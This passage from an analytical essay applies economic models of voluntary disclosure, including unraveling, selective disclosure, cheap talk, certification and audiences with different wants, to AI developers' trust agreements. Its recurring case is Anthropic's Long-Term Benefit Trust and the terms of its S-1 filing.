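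Later work suggests that commitments are more robust. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out strategies in which players sometimes choose at random. If these strategies are allowed and the noise is small, there is always an outcome in which the first mover keeps nearly all of the advantage. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that the first mover can keep the full advantage when the other side chooses how closely to look. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory experiment, varied the quality of the second player's signal and found that the behavior of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

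A little ambiguity is therefore probably tolerable. But a summary that omits the size of the majority needed to overrule the trustees is far more ambiguous than the slight noise in these models, because readers cannot tell whether the developer has committed itself to anything. Publishing the full text removes nearly all of that doubt, and not every outsider has to read it if lawyers and journalists do.

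The gain from a visible commitment offsets the cost of publishing. Suppose again that publishing costs 10, and that visible arrangements are worth 1.5 times their strength. The developer at the threshold, whose arrangements have strength *x*, gets 1.5*x* − 10 by publishing and *x*/2 by staying silent, so the threshold falls from 20 to 10. Developers with strong arrangements gain the most from visibility, which gives them another reason to publish.

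### When developers want flexibility

A commitment is most valuable just before other people make decisions they cannot easily reverse, such as a candidate's choice to leave a secure job for the developer or legislators' choice to rely on a company's promises instead of passing a law. A developer that wants to influence these decisions has a reason to publish. If it cares only about what a few large investors expect, it can show them the agreement in private and avoid the drawbacks of publishing.

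A developer may also want to stay free to change its governance arrangements. It may have designed a trust with no close precedent and expect to find mistakes in it, or it may expect its next investors to ask for different terms. OpenAI may be in this position if its agreement with the attorneys general gets in the way of a share sale. Terms are more awkward to change once they are public, and a developer that expects to change them gains less by committing itself.

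A developer can have flexible terms without keeping them secret. It can publish an agreement that lets two-thirds of stockholders change anything, and explain why it wants that option. Readers would then know how much the commitment was worth. Secrecy has a further advantage for the developer only if outsiders would think less of its arrangements if they saw them, or if it worries that they will overreact to harmless amendments. Publishing amendments, as the Oversight Board does, would make it easier for readers to tell routine changes from important ones.

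## Unknown side agreements, and summaries in place of texts

The cost of publishing explains silence best when everyone knows the document exists, and less when outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to publish. Smith, for example, suggests this cost as the reason companies black out parts of contracts they have to file. But a drug company that says nothing about a clinical trial may be hiding a failure or still waiting for the results.

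Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers would withhold news that affects their company's share price but not its future earnings. The voting threshold in a trust agreement is close to this kind of news, since competitors can do little with it. One of Dye's answers was that investors may not know whether the managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so only some managers with news disclose it.

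### Hiding among developers with nothing to show

Suppose that the strength of a developer's governance arrangements is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. With probability *p*, the developer has evidence, meaning a document that it could publish at no cost and outsiders could check. Otherwise it has nothing to publish and cannot prove that it has nothing. Developers with evidence publish it if their strength is above a threshold *t*.

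Two groups then stay silent:

- Developers without evidence make up 1 − *p* of the total and have an average strength of 1/2.
- Developers that have evidence but are below the threshold make up *pt* of the total and have an average strength of *t*/2.

Outsiders value a silent developer at the average of the two groups combined, which is ((1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2) / (1 − *p* + *pt*). A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

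*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The share of all developers that stay silent works out at √(1 − *p*).

| Chance of having evidence | Threshold, and value of silence | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
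| 1 | 0 | None | None |

Even a little doubt about whether developers have evidence lets some of them hide it. If 99 in 100 have evidence, nine of those can stay silent because outsiders can't tell them from the one that has none. The nine gain little, though, because outsiders value a silent developer at 0.09 and would be right nine times out of ten to suspect it of hiding something.

The threshold is always below the average strength, because a developer with average or better terms gains by publishing and stays silent only if it has nothing it can publish. Smith adds that no disclosure rule could make silence worth less than it is in equilibrium. With *p* at 0.5, silence is worth 0.41 at the threshold developers actually choose, compared with about 0.43 if they published everything above 0.2 or only what was above 0.6.

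When publishing has a fixed cost, fewer developers stay silent if the strength of their arrangements varies more. But when outsiders are unsure whether a developer has evidence it can publish, Smith shows that if strength follows a bell curve, neither its average nor its spread affects the chance of disclosure. If some trusts are worthless and others control the board, that variation gives outsiders good reason to doubt that a small cost explains a developer's silence, but no reason to doubt that the developer has nothing it can publish.

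### Reasons a developer might have nothing to publish

The simplest reason for a developer's silence about a side agreement is that no agreement exists. Outsiders who have never heard of a side agreement are in the situation shown in the table's top row, or a more extreme one. As *p* approaches zero, the value of silence approaches the average, 0.5, so a developer with a damaging side agreement loses nothing by keeping quiet about it.

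A reference in a public document can reveal that a side agreement exists without revealing its terms. The LessWrong author loops learned of Anthropic's voting agreement from a phrase in the certificate. After that, outsiders could ask for the agreement and draw conclusions from silence about it.

A developer could do the same deliberately by listing every agreement that affects who elects its directors or who can change its trust, with the date and parties of each. The list would reveal very little, and outsiders could then judge the developer's silence about each document separately. The developer would also need to state that the list is complete, which it cannot prove, but investors who relied on a false statement could sue. Contracts often contain a clause declaring that they are the whole agreement between the parties, but the clause covers only the people who signed, and stockholders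 can still make a separate agreement among themselves.

A developer may also stay silent because its terms are not settled, but this explanation gets weaker with time. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a new trust's terms are final, and a year later think there is a 90 percent chance. If nothing else changes, the value of silence falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A developer with terms at 0.3 would prefer to say nothing at first and to publish later, so late publication would be a mild sign that the terms are below average.

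A counterparty may also forbid publication. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which the cost of publishing is either zero or infinite, and a strict confidentiality clause acts like the infinite cost. But developers choose which clauses to sign, and a developer with weak terms may gladly accept a ban on publishing them, or even ask for one.

This greatly affects how outsiders should interpret silence. If a quarter of all developers are under such a ban, whatever their terms, the value of silence under the formula is 0.33. It falls to 0.21 if that quarter all come from the weaker half. A developer that cites a confidentiality clause would therefore be more convincing if it also disclosed who had asked for the clause and whether the developer had since requested permission to publish.

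Jung and Kwon describe how managers sometimes respond to bad news from another source by releasing information that shows things are not as bad as investors feared. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and a developer with terms at 0.15 has stayed silent. A leak convinces outsiders that a typical silent developer is worth only 0.1, so the developer publishes its agreement to correct them. It looks better than it did just after the leak, but outsiders now know that it could have published all along and was hiding its terms.

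None of this makes it much easier for a developer that has already announced a trust to withhold the rules for amending it, since *p* for those rules is then close to 1. Doubt remains only about documents that nobody has mentioned.

### Publishing some clauses and not others

A developer can publish some clauses of a trust agreement and withhold others. Hyun Song Shin studied the corresponding problem for companies with many projects, first in 1994 and later in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003). The manager learns the results of some projects and can prove them but does not have to report them. In equilibrium, the manager reports the successes and leaves out the failures, which economists call sanitization. Investors expect this and mark down every project the manager does not mention.

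Suppose that each important clause in a trust agreement is equally likely to favor the trustees or the investors, and that the developer has an 80 percent chance of being free to publish any given clause. The developer publishes every clause it can that favors the trustees and omits the rest. Out of 100 clauses, 50 favor the trustees, and the developer publishes 40 of those. Of the 60 it omits, 10 favor the trustees, so outsiders should put the chance that an omitted clause favors the trustees at one in six.

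If the agreement has ten important clauses and the developer publishes four, outsiders should expect about five of the ten to favor the trustees. A reader who thinks each omitted clause is as likely to favor the trustees as not would expect seven.

This calculation works only if outsiders know that there are ten clauses, and a summary normally doesn't show how much it leaves out. From the same four published clauses, outsiders would estimate that more than 80 percent of the agreement favors the trustees if it had five clauses, but only a third of it if it had 20.

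Readers of a redacted contract can see where each gap is and usually what kind of term belongs there. According to Rijo, Anthropic marked every redaction in the exhibits to its S-1 with the same symbol. The redacted items included the capacity figures tied to Amazon's funding and several prices at which debt could convert into stock. For governance documents, a text with visible redactions is therefore much better evidence than a summary, even if both reveal the same number of clauses.

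Shin's 2003 paper also predicts that a company's share price will vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one, because a manager who reports few successes leaves investors uncertain about many projects. Similarly, a short list of favorable clauses should leave outsiders more pessimistic but also less certain, and so more likely to change their minds when they see the full text.

An audience may get no more out of developers by setting rules in advance than by responding sensibly to what they disclose. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares an audience that commits itself to a policy for rewarding evidence with one that simply responds to what it receives, and shows that the outcome is the same under fairly natural conditions. Under those conditions, an investor would gain nothing by announcing, for example, that it will treat any trust with undisclosed override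 terms as worthless. The result assumes that the audience draws the right inference from an omission, so a public rule might still help if many outsiders would otherwise overlook it.

### Vague but true statements

Developers can also describe a clause loosely. A definition in the lecture *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2023) covers this. Let *M(x)* be the set of messages that a firm of type *x* can send. Sending the message *m* then proves only that the firm is one of the types with *m* in *M(x)*.

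Suppose three developers each have a trust, and overriding it takes 67 percent of the vote at the first, 75 percent at the second and 85 percent at the third. All three can truthfully write "at least two-thirds", so readers can't tell them apart by that phrase. They could identify the third if it wrote "85 percent", because the other two can't truthfully write that.

Grossman's buyers would interpret "at least two-thirds" as 67. But suppose that half of the developers at each level cannot give an exact number, perhaps because a counterparty objects. The developers at 75 and 85 that can give an exact number still do. Everyone else uses the vague phrase, and the average threshold in that group is 73.5. A developer at 67 that could have given its exact number therefore looks better than it is by using the vague phrase.

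Vague wording and missing evidence thus reinforce each other. The vague phrase would be harmless if every developer could be exact, but it becomes useful to weak developers once some strong ones have an excuse for it. Outsiders can limit the damage by asking whether the excuse applies. For instance, a threshold that rises on a schedule is hard to state as a single number, but the developer could publish the schedule.

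### Blog posts, lawyers' summaries and statements of principle

Most public information about governance arrangements comes from one of these three sources, and each has different weaknesses as evidence.

A company blog post is partly verifiable. Investors who have read the contracts would notice a false number or date, but words such as "independent" can describe many different arrangements. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post introducing the trust, is a mild case of selective disclosure. It does not fit strict sanitization because it included what was probably the least favorable term for the trustees, the stockholders' power to overrule them.

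The post left out the duty to consult the chief executive about new trustees, the limits on the trustees' access to information, and stockholders' right to enforce the trust. All three give others some power over the trustees. A reader who assumed that the omitted terms would mostly weaken the trustees' independence would have been right, although a short post for a general audience has to leave something out.

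The company's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, published those three terms in their summary. They knew what was in the documents, and a misleading account could have damaged their professional reputations. They also wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the "key agreements" between the trust and the company all used a single set of rules for important amendments. If so, none of these documents contained an easier way to change the trust. The statement did not cover agreements among stockholders.

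Lawyers cannot normally publish a client's confidential terms without permission, however, so the company had a say over both summaries. Neither included the majority needed to overrule the trustees. The second summary is therefore not independent evidence of what that majority is. If anything, it makes it less likely that the company left out the number by accident.

A statement of principles that binds nobody, such as the OpenAI Charter, is even weaker evidence. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker's interests are close enough to the audience's.

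To see how, suppose that strength is again equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The audience wants an accurate estimate, and each developer wants the audience to overestimate its strength by an amount *b*. Developers can describe themselves only as "weak" or "strong". Let *a* be the strength that separates the two groups. The audience's estimate is *a*/2 for a developer that chooses "weak" and (1 + *a*)/2 for one that chooses "strong".

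A developer at the dividing line *a* would like an estimate of *a* + *b*. It is indifferent between the two words if *a* + *b* is halfway between the two estimates, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.1, developers below 0.3 admit that they are weak, because an estimate of 0.15 is closer to what they want than 0.65. If *b* is 0.25 or more, there is no dividing line, and every developer calls itself strong, so the word conveys no information.

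A developer that simply wants the highest possible valuation is far beyond that point, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about who controls it from its general statements about putting humanity first. Those statements may be more informative to people whose interests are closer to the developer's. For example, a developer gains little from recruiting researchers who will resign when they find out how it really works, so it has some reason to be candid with them.

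Statements of principle can also gain force if a binding contract refers to them, or if they contain a promise specific enough for outsiders to notice if the developer breaks it. "We will publish any amendment within 30 days" is still only a promise, but after the first amendment everyone can check whether the developer kept it.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that a message nobody can verify may also be informative if the sender publicly spends money on it. In their example, however, firms that cannot afford verification have to spend an amount equal to their entire valuation, so they gain nothing. A developer would do better to publish the text.

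### An outside reader

In the AI Lab Watch post, Stein-Perlman suggested that an auditor could read Anthropic's trust agreement and report on it. The auditor could confirm, without revealing anything about suppliers, that the trust is hard to override, and could also look at the side agreements. How much the public would learn depends on what the auditor has reason to report.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) showed that intermediaries that find out a seller's quality and then choose what to tell buyers may reveal very little. In some settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it still captures much of the value of the trade.

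Suppose that strength runs from 0 to 100, that developers cannot prove their own strength, and that a single certifier sells a certificate reading "reviewed" for 49. Outsiders value any developer without a certificate at 0. Every developer then buys one, even those with terrible terms, because outsiders value certified developers at their average strength of 50, which leaves each developer with 1 after the fee. The certifier collects 49 from each developer, and outsiders learn nothing about any developer's strength.

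*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) analyzes a version in which the certifier charges sellers the full value of being taken for average. Only the very worst seller goes without a certificate, so buyers are right to assume the worst about any seller who lacks one. That assumption normally pushes sellers to disclose information, but here it makes an uninformative certificate worth buying.

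Unlike these sellers, AI developers can publish their agreements. A developer with strong terms that would lose little by publishing them would not pay 49 for an uninformative certificate, so most customers would be developers that have weak terms or would lose a lot by publishing. A nonprofit or academic reader would also have less interest in maximizing fees. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation, which is a reason to let more than one reader see the documents.

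Even honest certifiers often publish only a pass or a fail. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label indicates only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy cost.

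One argument for coarse grades is that they can attract more applicants. Suppose a review costs the developer 45. If the reader publishes exact results, only developers above 90 apply, because the threshold is twice the cost. If the reader instead passes everyone above 50, all of those developers apply, because a pass makes a developer worth 75, or 30 after the cost, while a developer without one is worth 25. Outsiders then learn whether each developer is above or below 50, instead of learning exact results for only one in ten.

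At a cost of 10, exact results would be better than a bare pass, because 80 percent of developers would still apply. A lawyer can read a trust agreement in a few days, and the override terms are not very sensitive, so the case for a bare pass is weak here.

A vague report also gives developers little reason to improve their governance arrangements. The sellers in Lizzeri's model cannot change their quality, but developers negotiate their arrangements. If they know that a reader will write only that the terms are "reasonable", they gain nothing by holding out for better ones. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) makes this point about certifiers in general. It adds that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, but once its reports matter, low-quality producers may offer to pay for good ones. An AI developer could have a similar effect without offering a bribe, since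 a reader who hopes for more work or continued access has a reason to report favorably.

Although that might be a reason for outsiders to choose the reader, Stahl and Strausz (2017) find an advantage in having the seller commission the review. When sellers order reviews, a seller without one probably has something to conceal, whereas buyers can't infer anything about quality from a missing review if ordering it was up to them. As a compromise, the developer could publicly commission the review and let somebody else, such as a university or a group of employees, pick the reader.

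Celik and Strausz are more optimistic than Lizzeri about disclosure of what a seller already knows, as distinct from new evidence that only a test can produce. In their model, a certifier with no competitors reveals everything the seller knows, because it can charge for doing so. One way is to offer the same uninformative test at many prices and let buyers see which price each seller pays. Buyers treat a high price as a sign of high quality. In this simplest version, though, every seller makes zero profit whichever price it picks, so it has no positive reason to choose the one that reflects its true quality.

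The same certifier deliberately limits new evidence. If weak sellers get more informative tests, strong sellers gain more by posing as weak ones, and the certifier has to leave strong sellers a larger profit to prevent this.

A developer knows the text of its own trust agreement but may not know how a court would interpret an ambiguous amendment clause, or whether the trustees would get the information they need in time to stop a release. Finding out takes new legal analysis or a rehearsal, and Celik and Strausz's result suggests that a paid reader would do too little of both. Their model also assumes that everyone can see which review the seller ordered. A developer that hires a reader should therefore publish the instructions and the fee, so that outsiders know what the reader did not examine.

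The most useful report would state what vote is needed to amend the trust, which shares count towards that vote and who can call it. But a developer willing to let a reader publish those facts could publish them itself. The reader would mainly be useful for checking that no other contract changes them. The reader can check only the files the developer hands over, so the developer would still have to state publicly that it had held nothing back.

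## Audiences that want different things

Suppose an outside reader reports that stockholders can never overrule a developer's trustees. Employees who worry about safety would probably welcome the news, but some investors would not. In the five-developer example, every outsider preferred a developer at 100 to one at 80, so the strongest developers had a reason to publish first. If outsiders disagree about which arrangements are better, it is no longer clear which developers have that reason.

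### Why a strong trust can worry investors

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors would have been legally obliged to sell even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price, and trustees who elect the directors could make a refusal even more likely. A refusal might have pleased some of Twitter's users, but its stockholders would have missed out on a very good price. According to the story, shareholders generally do not prefer this kind of company, because it gives the board more power than it gives them.

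Investors don't always object, though. Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, became a public benefit corporation in 2021, a change that requires stockholders' approval under Delaware law. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its investors may not mind a strong trust, or they may have concluded from the terms that Anthropic's trust was weak.

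### When full disclosure survives disagreement

Milgrom's result covers a firm that always wants its audience to think as well of it as possible. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, showed that full disclosure can also occur when the response a firm wants depends on its type, as long as its preferences meet certain conditions. Those conditions cover all the cheap-talk games that Crawford and Sobel studied, including the one in which every developer called itself strong. If the same developers can publish documents that prove their strength, they all do so, because outsiders can assume that a silent developer is the weakest possible.

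*Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) uses the term "worst case inference" for a belief about a silent group that leaves no member better off than if the audience knew the truth about that member. Full disclosure is possible only if the audience can form such a belief about every group that might stay silent.

The worst case can lie in the middle of the scale. Mathis gives the example of a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis before agreeing to surgery. Both want more surgery for a more serious condition, but the doctor wants less than a fairly healthy patient does and more than a very sick one does. If the doctor says nothing, the patient can assume the condition is moderate and agree to a moderate amount of surgery. The doctor would consider that too much if the patient is healthy and too little if the patient is sick, so the doctor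 does better by giving the diagnosis.

If the doctor instead wants to treat everyone moderately, the middling assumption is what the doctor hopes for, and Seidmann and Winter's conditions no longer hold. A developer is in a similar position if it wants to look moderate whatever its trust agreement contains.

### Why a cautious developer may stay silent

In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) describe firms that want to look moderate because they are risk-averse and do not know what their audience prefers.

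Suppose that the strength of a developer's trust is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that its reader is equally likely to want a strong trust or a weak one. The developer does not know which the reader wants. The trust's fit is its strength for a reader who wants a strong trust, and 1 minus its strength for a reader who wants a weak one. The developer's payoff is the square root of the fit that the reader perceives, so a drop in perceived fit hurts the developer more than an equal rise helps it.

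| Developer with a trust of strength 0.9 | Reader wants a strong trust | Reader wants a weak trust | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Stays silent, and the reader assumes 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The developer does better by staying silent, and so would a developer with a strength of 0.1. Only a developer at exactly 0.5 does equally well either way. If all developers stay silent, their average strength is 0.5, so outsiders are right to assume 0.5.

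Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if outsiders take silence as a sign of, say, the weakest possible trust. But the developer with the strongest possible trust has just as much reason to stay silent. If outsiders suspect both extremes equally, their estimate returns to 0.5 and silence is advantageous again.

The result changes if the developer doesn't mind risk, so that its payoff is simply the perceived fit. With even odds, publishing a strength of 0.9 yields either 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5, the same as silence, so the developer is indifferent. But if there is a 60 percent chance that the reader wants a strong trust, the average payoff from publishing is 0.4 plus a fifth of the strength, which is 0.58 for the developer at 0.9. Stronger developers always gain more from publishing, so unraveling starts again with the strongest. In *Silence is Safest*, their summary of the paper on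 the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bond and Zeng also say that uncertainty about the audience does not stop unraveling unless the firm dislikes risk.

A developer that knows what its reader wants also has to disclose eventually, as in the five-developer example. If the reader wants a weak trust, the developers with the weakest trusts publish first, and the reader comes to see silence as a sign of a strong trust.

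But outsiders may not know which reader the developer is trying to please. Suppose that half of all developers want to look strong and publish if their strength is above 0.5, while the other half want to look weak and publish if it is below 0.5. Half of all developers then stay silent, and their average strength is 0.5, so outsiders learn nothing on average from silence. This result holds even if no developer minds risk. It also supports the commenter who replied to Stein-Perlman that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms from investors. Silence about the trust is evidence of weak terms only to the extent that outsiders know Anthropic wanted the trust to look strong.

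In Bond and Zeng's model, only firms in the middle disclose. The example produces the same pattern if weak trusts are more common than strong ones. Suppose a developer is twice as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. Outsiders then value silence at 0.4, the developers between 0.4 and 0.6 publish, and the other 80 percent, including both the strongest and the weakest trusts, stay silent.

Readers' own dislike of risk instead encourages disclosure, because cautious readers mark down a developer whose arrangements they don't know. For the developer at 0.9, publishing is worth as much as a certain fit of 0.4, so it publishes if readers lower their estimate for silence from 0.5 to below 0.4.

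Bond and Zeng think their model can explain why some firms do not disclose executive pay or their environmental and social performance. They also cite research showing that top business schools are less likely to disclose their rankings than middling ones. The rankings research is weaker support for the model, because applicants presumably all prefer a higher-ranked school. A top school may instead stay silent because everyone already knows it is good.

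How well the model fits AI developers depends mostly on whether they are unsure what their audience wants. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably guess what a large investor or a safety researcher wants, but their difficulty is that investors and researchers will both read anything the companies publish.

### One announcement, two audiences

The table also applies to a developer that cares equally about two readers who want opposite things. The developer knows that publishing a strength of 0.9 will please one reader and annoy the other, and that silence will leave both moderately satisfied.

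*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how a second audience affects claims that nobody can check. A speaker knows which of two things is true and can talk to each audience in private or to both in public. In private, the speaker tells an audience the truth only if lying to that audience would never bring a gain. In public, the speaker weighs the combined gains and losses from both audiences, so the presence of one audience can keep the speaker honest with the other or make honesty impossible.

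Suppose that a developer's trust is either strong or weak, and that recruits want a strong one while investors want a weak one. If the trust is strong, the developer gains 3 with recruits and loses 2 with investors by being honest. If the trust is weak, it loses 2 with recruits and gains 3 with investors by being honest. In private, the developer would tell every recruit that its trust is strong and every investor that it is weak, so neither group would believe it. In public, it has to tell both groups the same thing, and it gains 1 overall by being honest in either case, so both groups can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

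The example depends on developers with strong trusts caring more about recruits, and developers with weak trusts caring more about investors. If recruits always counted for 3 and investors for 2, a developer with a weak trust would gain 1 by publicly claiming that its trust was strong, so its public statements would carry no information.

A speaker may also do better by leaving its audiences uncertain. In another of Farrell and Gibbons' examples, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay if there is a reasonable chance of getting it, so the boss keeps both by saying nothing. Similarly, suppose that a researcher will join a developer if she sees at least a 40 percent chance that its trust is strong, and that an investor will put in money if he sees at least a 40 percent chance that it is weak. If both think the odds are even, the developer gets both, but it would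 lose one of them if it gave clear evidence either way. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, suspected Anthropic of something like this in its S-1, where he thought it was trying to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

Outsiders can check a trust agreement, unlike these claims. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) found that mutual discipline can no longer occur when statements are verifiable. It also found that a speaker may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public, and that in those cases the speaker is always better off speaking in public.

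The developer at 0.9 shows why. If it can show its agreement to each reader separately, the reader who wants a strong trust takes silence as a sign of weakness, and the reader who wants a weak trust takes it as a sign of strength. The developer therefore reveals its strength to both and gets 0.63 on average. If it can only publish to everyone, it can stay silent and get 0.71. A policy of never giving private briefings can therefore help a developer avoid disclosing its agreement to anyone, though the policy may look fair.

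### What investors can read in private

Investors can read the contracts they sign with a developer. It is less clear whether Anthropic's private investors also read its trust agreement. Morley and colleagues said that some stockholders have the right to enforce the trust. That right would be of little use to anyone who could not read the trust's terms, but it does not show which investors read the agreement or when.

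Access was probably more limited for people planning to buy shares on the stock market. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a meeting Anthropic held for such investors shortly before its listing. Executives talked about fast-growing revenue and improving technology, while the terms of the trust remained undisclosed. The story appeared on 22 October, four days before the S-1 made the agreement public.

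Investors who have read a developer's trust agreement privately will not think worse of the developer for keeping it from the public, which removes one reason to publish it. But the developer also loses an excuse for silence, because publishing a strong agreement cannot alarm investors who already know that it is strong. If Anthropic's main investors had read the terms, fear of their reaction cannot explain why it withheld the voting threshold from everyone else, though it might still have worried about smaller investors or ones it hoped to attract later.

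Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC adopted in 2000, requires a listed company that privately reveals material information to promptly share it with the whole market. Duke University's *Selective Private Disclosure* (2023) nevertheless describes private disclosure to a select few as "alive and well". The rule could make a listed developer less open in some ways. Bond and Zeng find that firms disclose less when all disclosure has to be public, because they can no longer tell each audience what it wants to hear. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Fair Disclosure Rules Lead to More or Less Information?*, managers who have to inform a broader audience may even choose not to gather information for themselves.

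These effects matter less for the trust agreement, which already exists and which Anthropic had to file, than for information a developer has yet to produce. For example, a developer might not commission a legal opinion on an ambiguous amendment clause if sharing the result with its largest investors meant disclosing it to everyone.

### Whose opinion moves a developer

A developer has a reason to publish its governance documents only if some audience would learn something new from them and could then reward or punish the developer. We should therefore expect developers to direct voluntary disclosure at audiences that are both uninformed and powerful.

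The fixed-cost model shows how much private access can matter. Suppose again that strength runs from 0 to 100 and that publishing costs 10. Let *u* be the share of the developer's reputational concern that relates to uninformed audiences. Informed audiences value the developer at its true strength whether or not it publishes, so they don't affect its decision. A developer at the threshold *x* gains *ux*/2 by publishing. This gain must equal the cost of 10, so *x* = 20/*u*.

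| Share of concern that relates to uninformed audiences | Disclosure threshold | Share that publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 | 80% |
| 50% | 40 | 60% |
| 25% | 80 | 20% |
| 20% or less | 100 or above | None |

If investors with private access account for 80 percent of what a developer cares about, even the strongest developer will not publish if publishing costs 10. All developers would still publish if it were free, however little they cared about people without private access. Private access therefore makes a small publishing cost much more effective at keeping developers silent.

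The main audiences differ both in what they know and in what they can do:

- Large private investors have the most leverage, but they can ask to read the documents. Anthropic's S-1 describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. They cannot use votes against the company, but it depends on some of them for money and computing power.
- Investors on the stock market also have a lot of leverage, and many know little before a listing. The law requires the developer to file its documents at just the moment when their opinion starts to matter, so its choice to publish then reveals little.
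- Employees and recruits can do real damage by leaving or refusing to join, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. A developer can show its agreement to staff in confidence, but it is harder to do this for everyone who might apply. The most plausible voluntary disclosure is therefore aimed at recruits.
- Large business customers can also ask for documents, but they may care more about reliability than about trustees. Some may even dislike a developer that limits itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing lists the Pentagon, with which Anthropic has a dispute over military uses of Claude, among the risks to its business.
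- Regulators have a lot of power, but they often see the documents long before the public does. Legislators are a better target for voluntary disclosure, because they can pass laws but do not normally see a company's contracts.
- The public knows the least and has little direct leverage.

Meta's Oversight Board fits the prediction. In the board's published trust agreement, Meta states that it intends to follow the board's decisions on individual posts. The audiences Meta wanted to reassure, including users and legislators, could see the agreement only because it was published. The board has no say in who controls Meta, so investors had little reason to object. A trust that elects most of a company's directors is a harder case, because the same powers that reassure the public may worry investors.

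The strongest argument against the prediction is that the public has plenty of indirect leverage. Researchers may not want to work for a company their friends distrust, and legislators respond to voters. Even investors who know exactly what a trust agreement contains have reason to care what others think of it, because a bad reputation can lower the value of their shares. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that damage to Dario Amodei's reputation was a risk to the business. In the table, this leverage would raise the share of concern that relates to uninformed audiences. If that share rose from 25 to 50 percent, the threshold would fall from 80 to 40, and three times as many developers would publish.

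This indirect pressure is probably weaker for a missing clause than for a scandal. A voter can easily form an opinion about a chief executive but is unlikely to notice that a blog post left out a voting threshold. Experiments suggest that even attentive people can read too little into silence. A few specialists can notice such omissions, as Stein-Perlman did in May 2024, but Anthropic's agreement stayed private for more than two years after that, until the company had to file it. One case can't show whether public pressure was too weak or the company had too much to lose by publishing. Better evidence that indirect pressure works would be a developer that published its override terms after public criticism, at a time when it was not preparing to list its shares, competing unusually hard for staff or trying to head off a law.

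## What experiments and field studies show about silence

When Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic had left out the voting threshold for overruling its trust, he took the omission as a bad sign. The unraveling argument holds only if audiences routinely interpret omissions this way. Economists have tested whether they do, in laboratory experiments where volunteers guess numbers and in field studies of people buying film tickets, groceries and business degrees.

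Firms may stay silent because of publishing costs, or because the audience is unsure whether they have anything to publish, so silence alone does not show that the audience is too trusting. In those cases a rational audience is still right about silent firms on average, while one that isn't skeptical enough overrates them. The most useful evidence therefore compares what people expected from silent firms with what those firms were hiding.

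### Hidden numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simple game in which a sender decides whether to show private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, so senders with bad news had good reason to withhold it.

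*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) used this design in one part of an experiment with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and either showed it to a randomly chosen receiver or sent nothing. Senders did better when the receiver guessed a high number, and receivers did better when they guessed accurately. Showing the number was free, everyone knew that the sender had one, and the sender could not lie about it. Premises 1 to 4 therefore held by design, so only the players' reasoning could go wrong.

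If everyone had reasoned perfectly, senders would have shown their number at least five times out of six, since only those with a 0 had nothing to gain. They showed it 51.5 percent of the time. Senders with a 0 or a 1 almost never showed it, while 40 percent of those with a 2 and more than 80 percent of those with a 3, 4 or 5 did.

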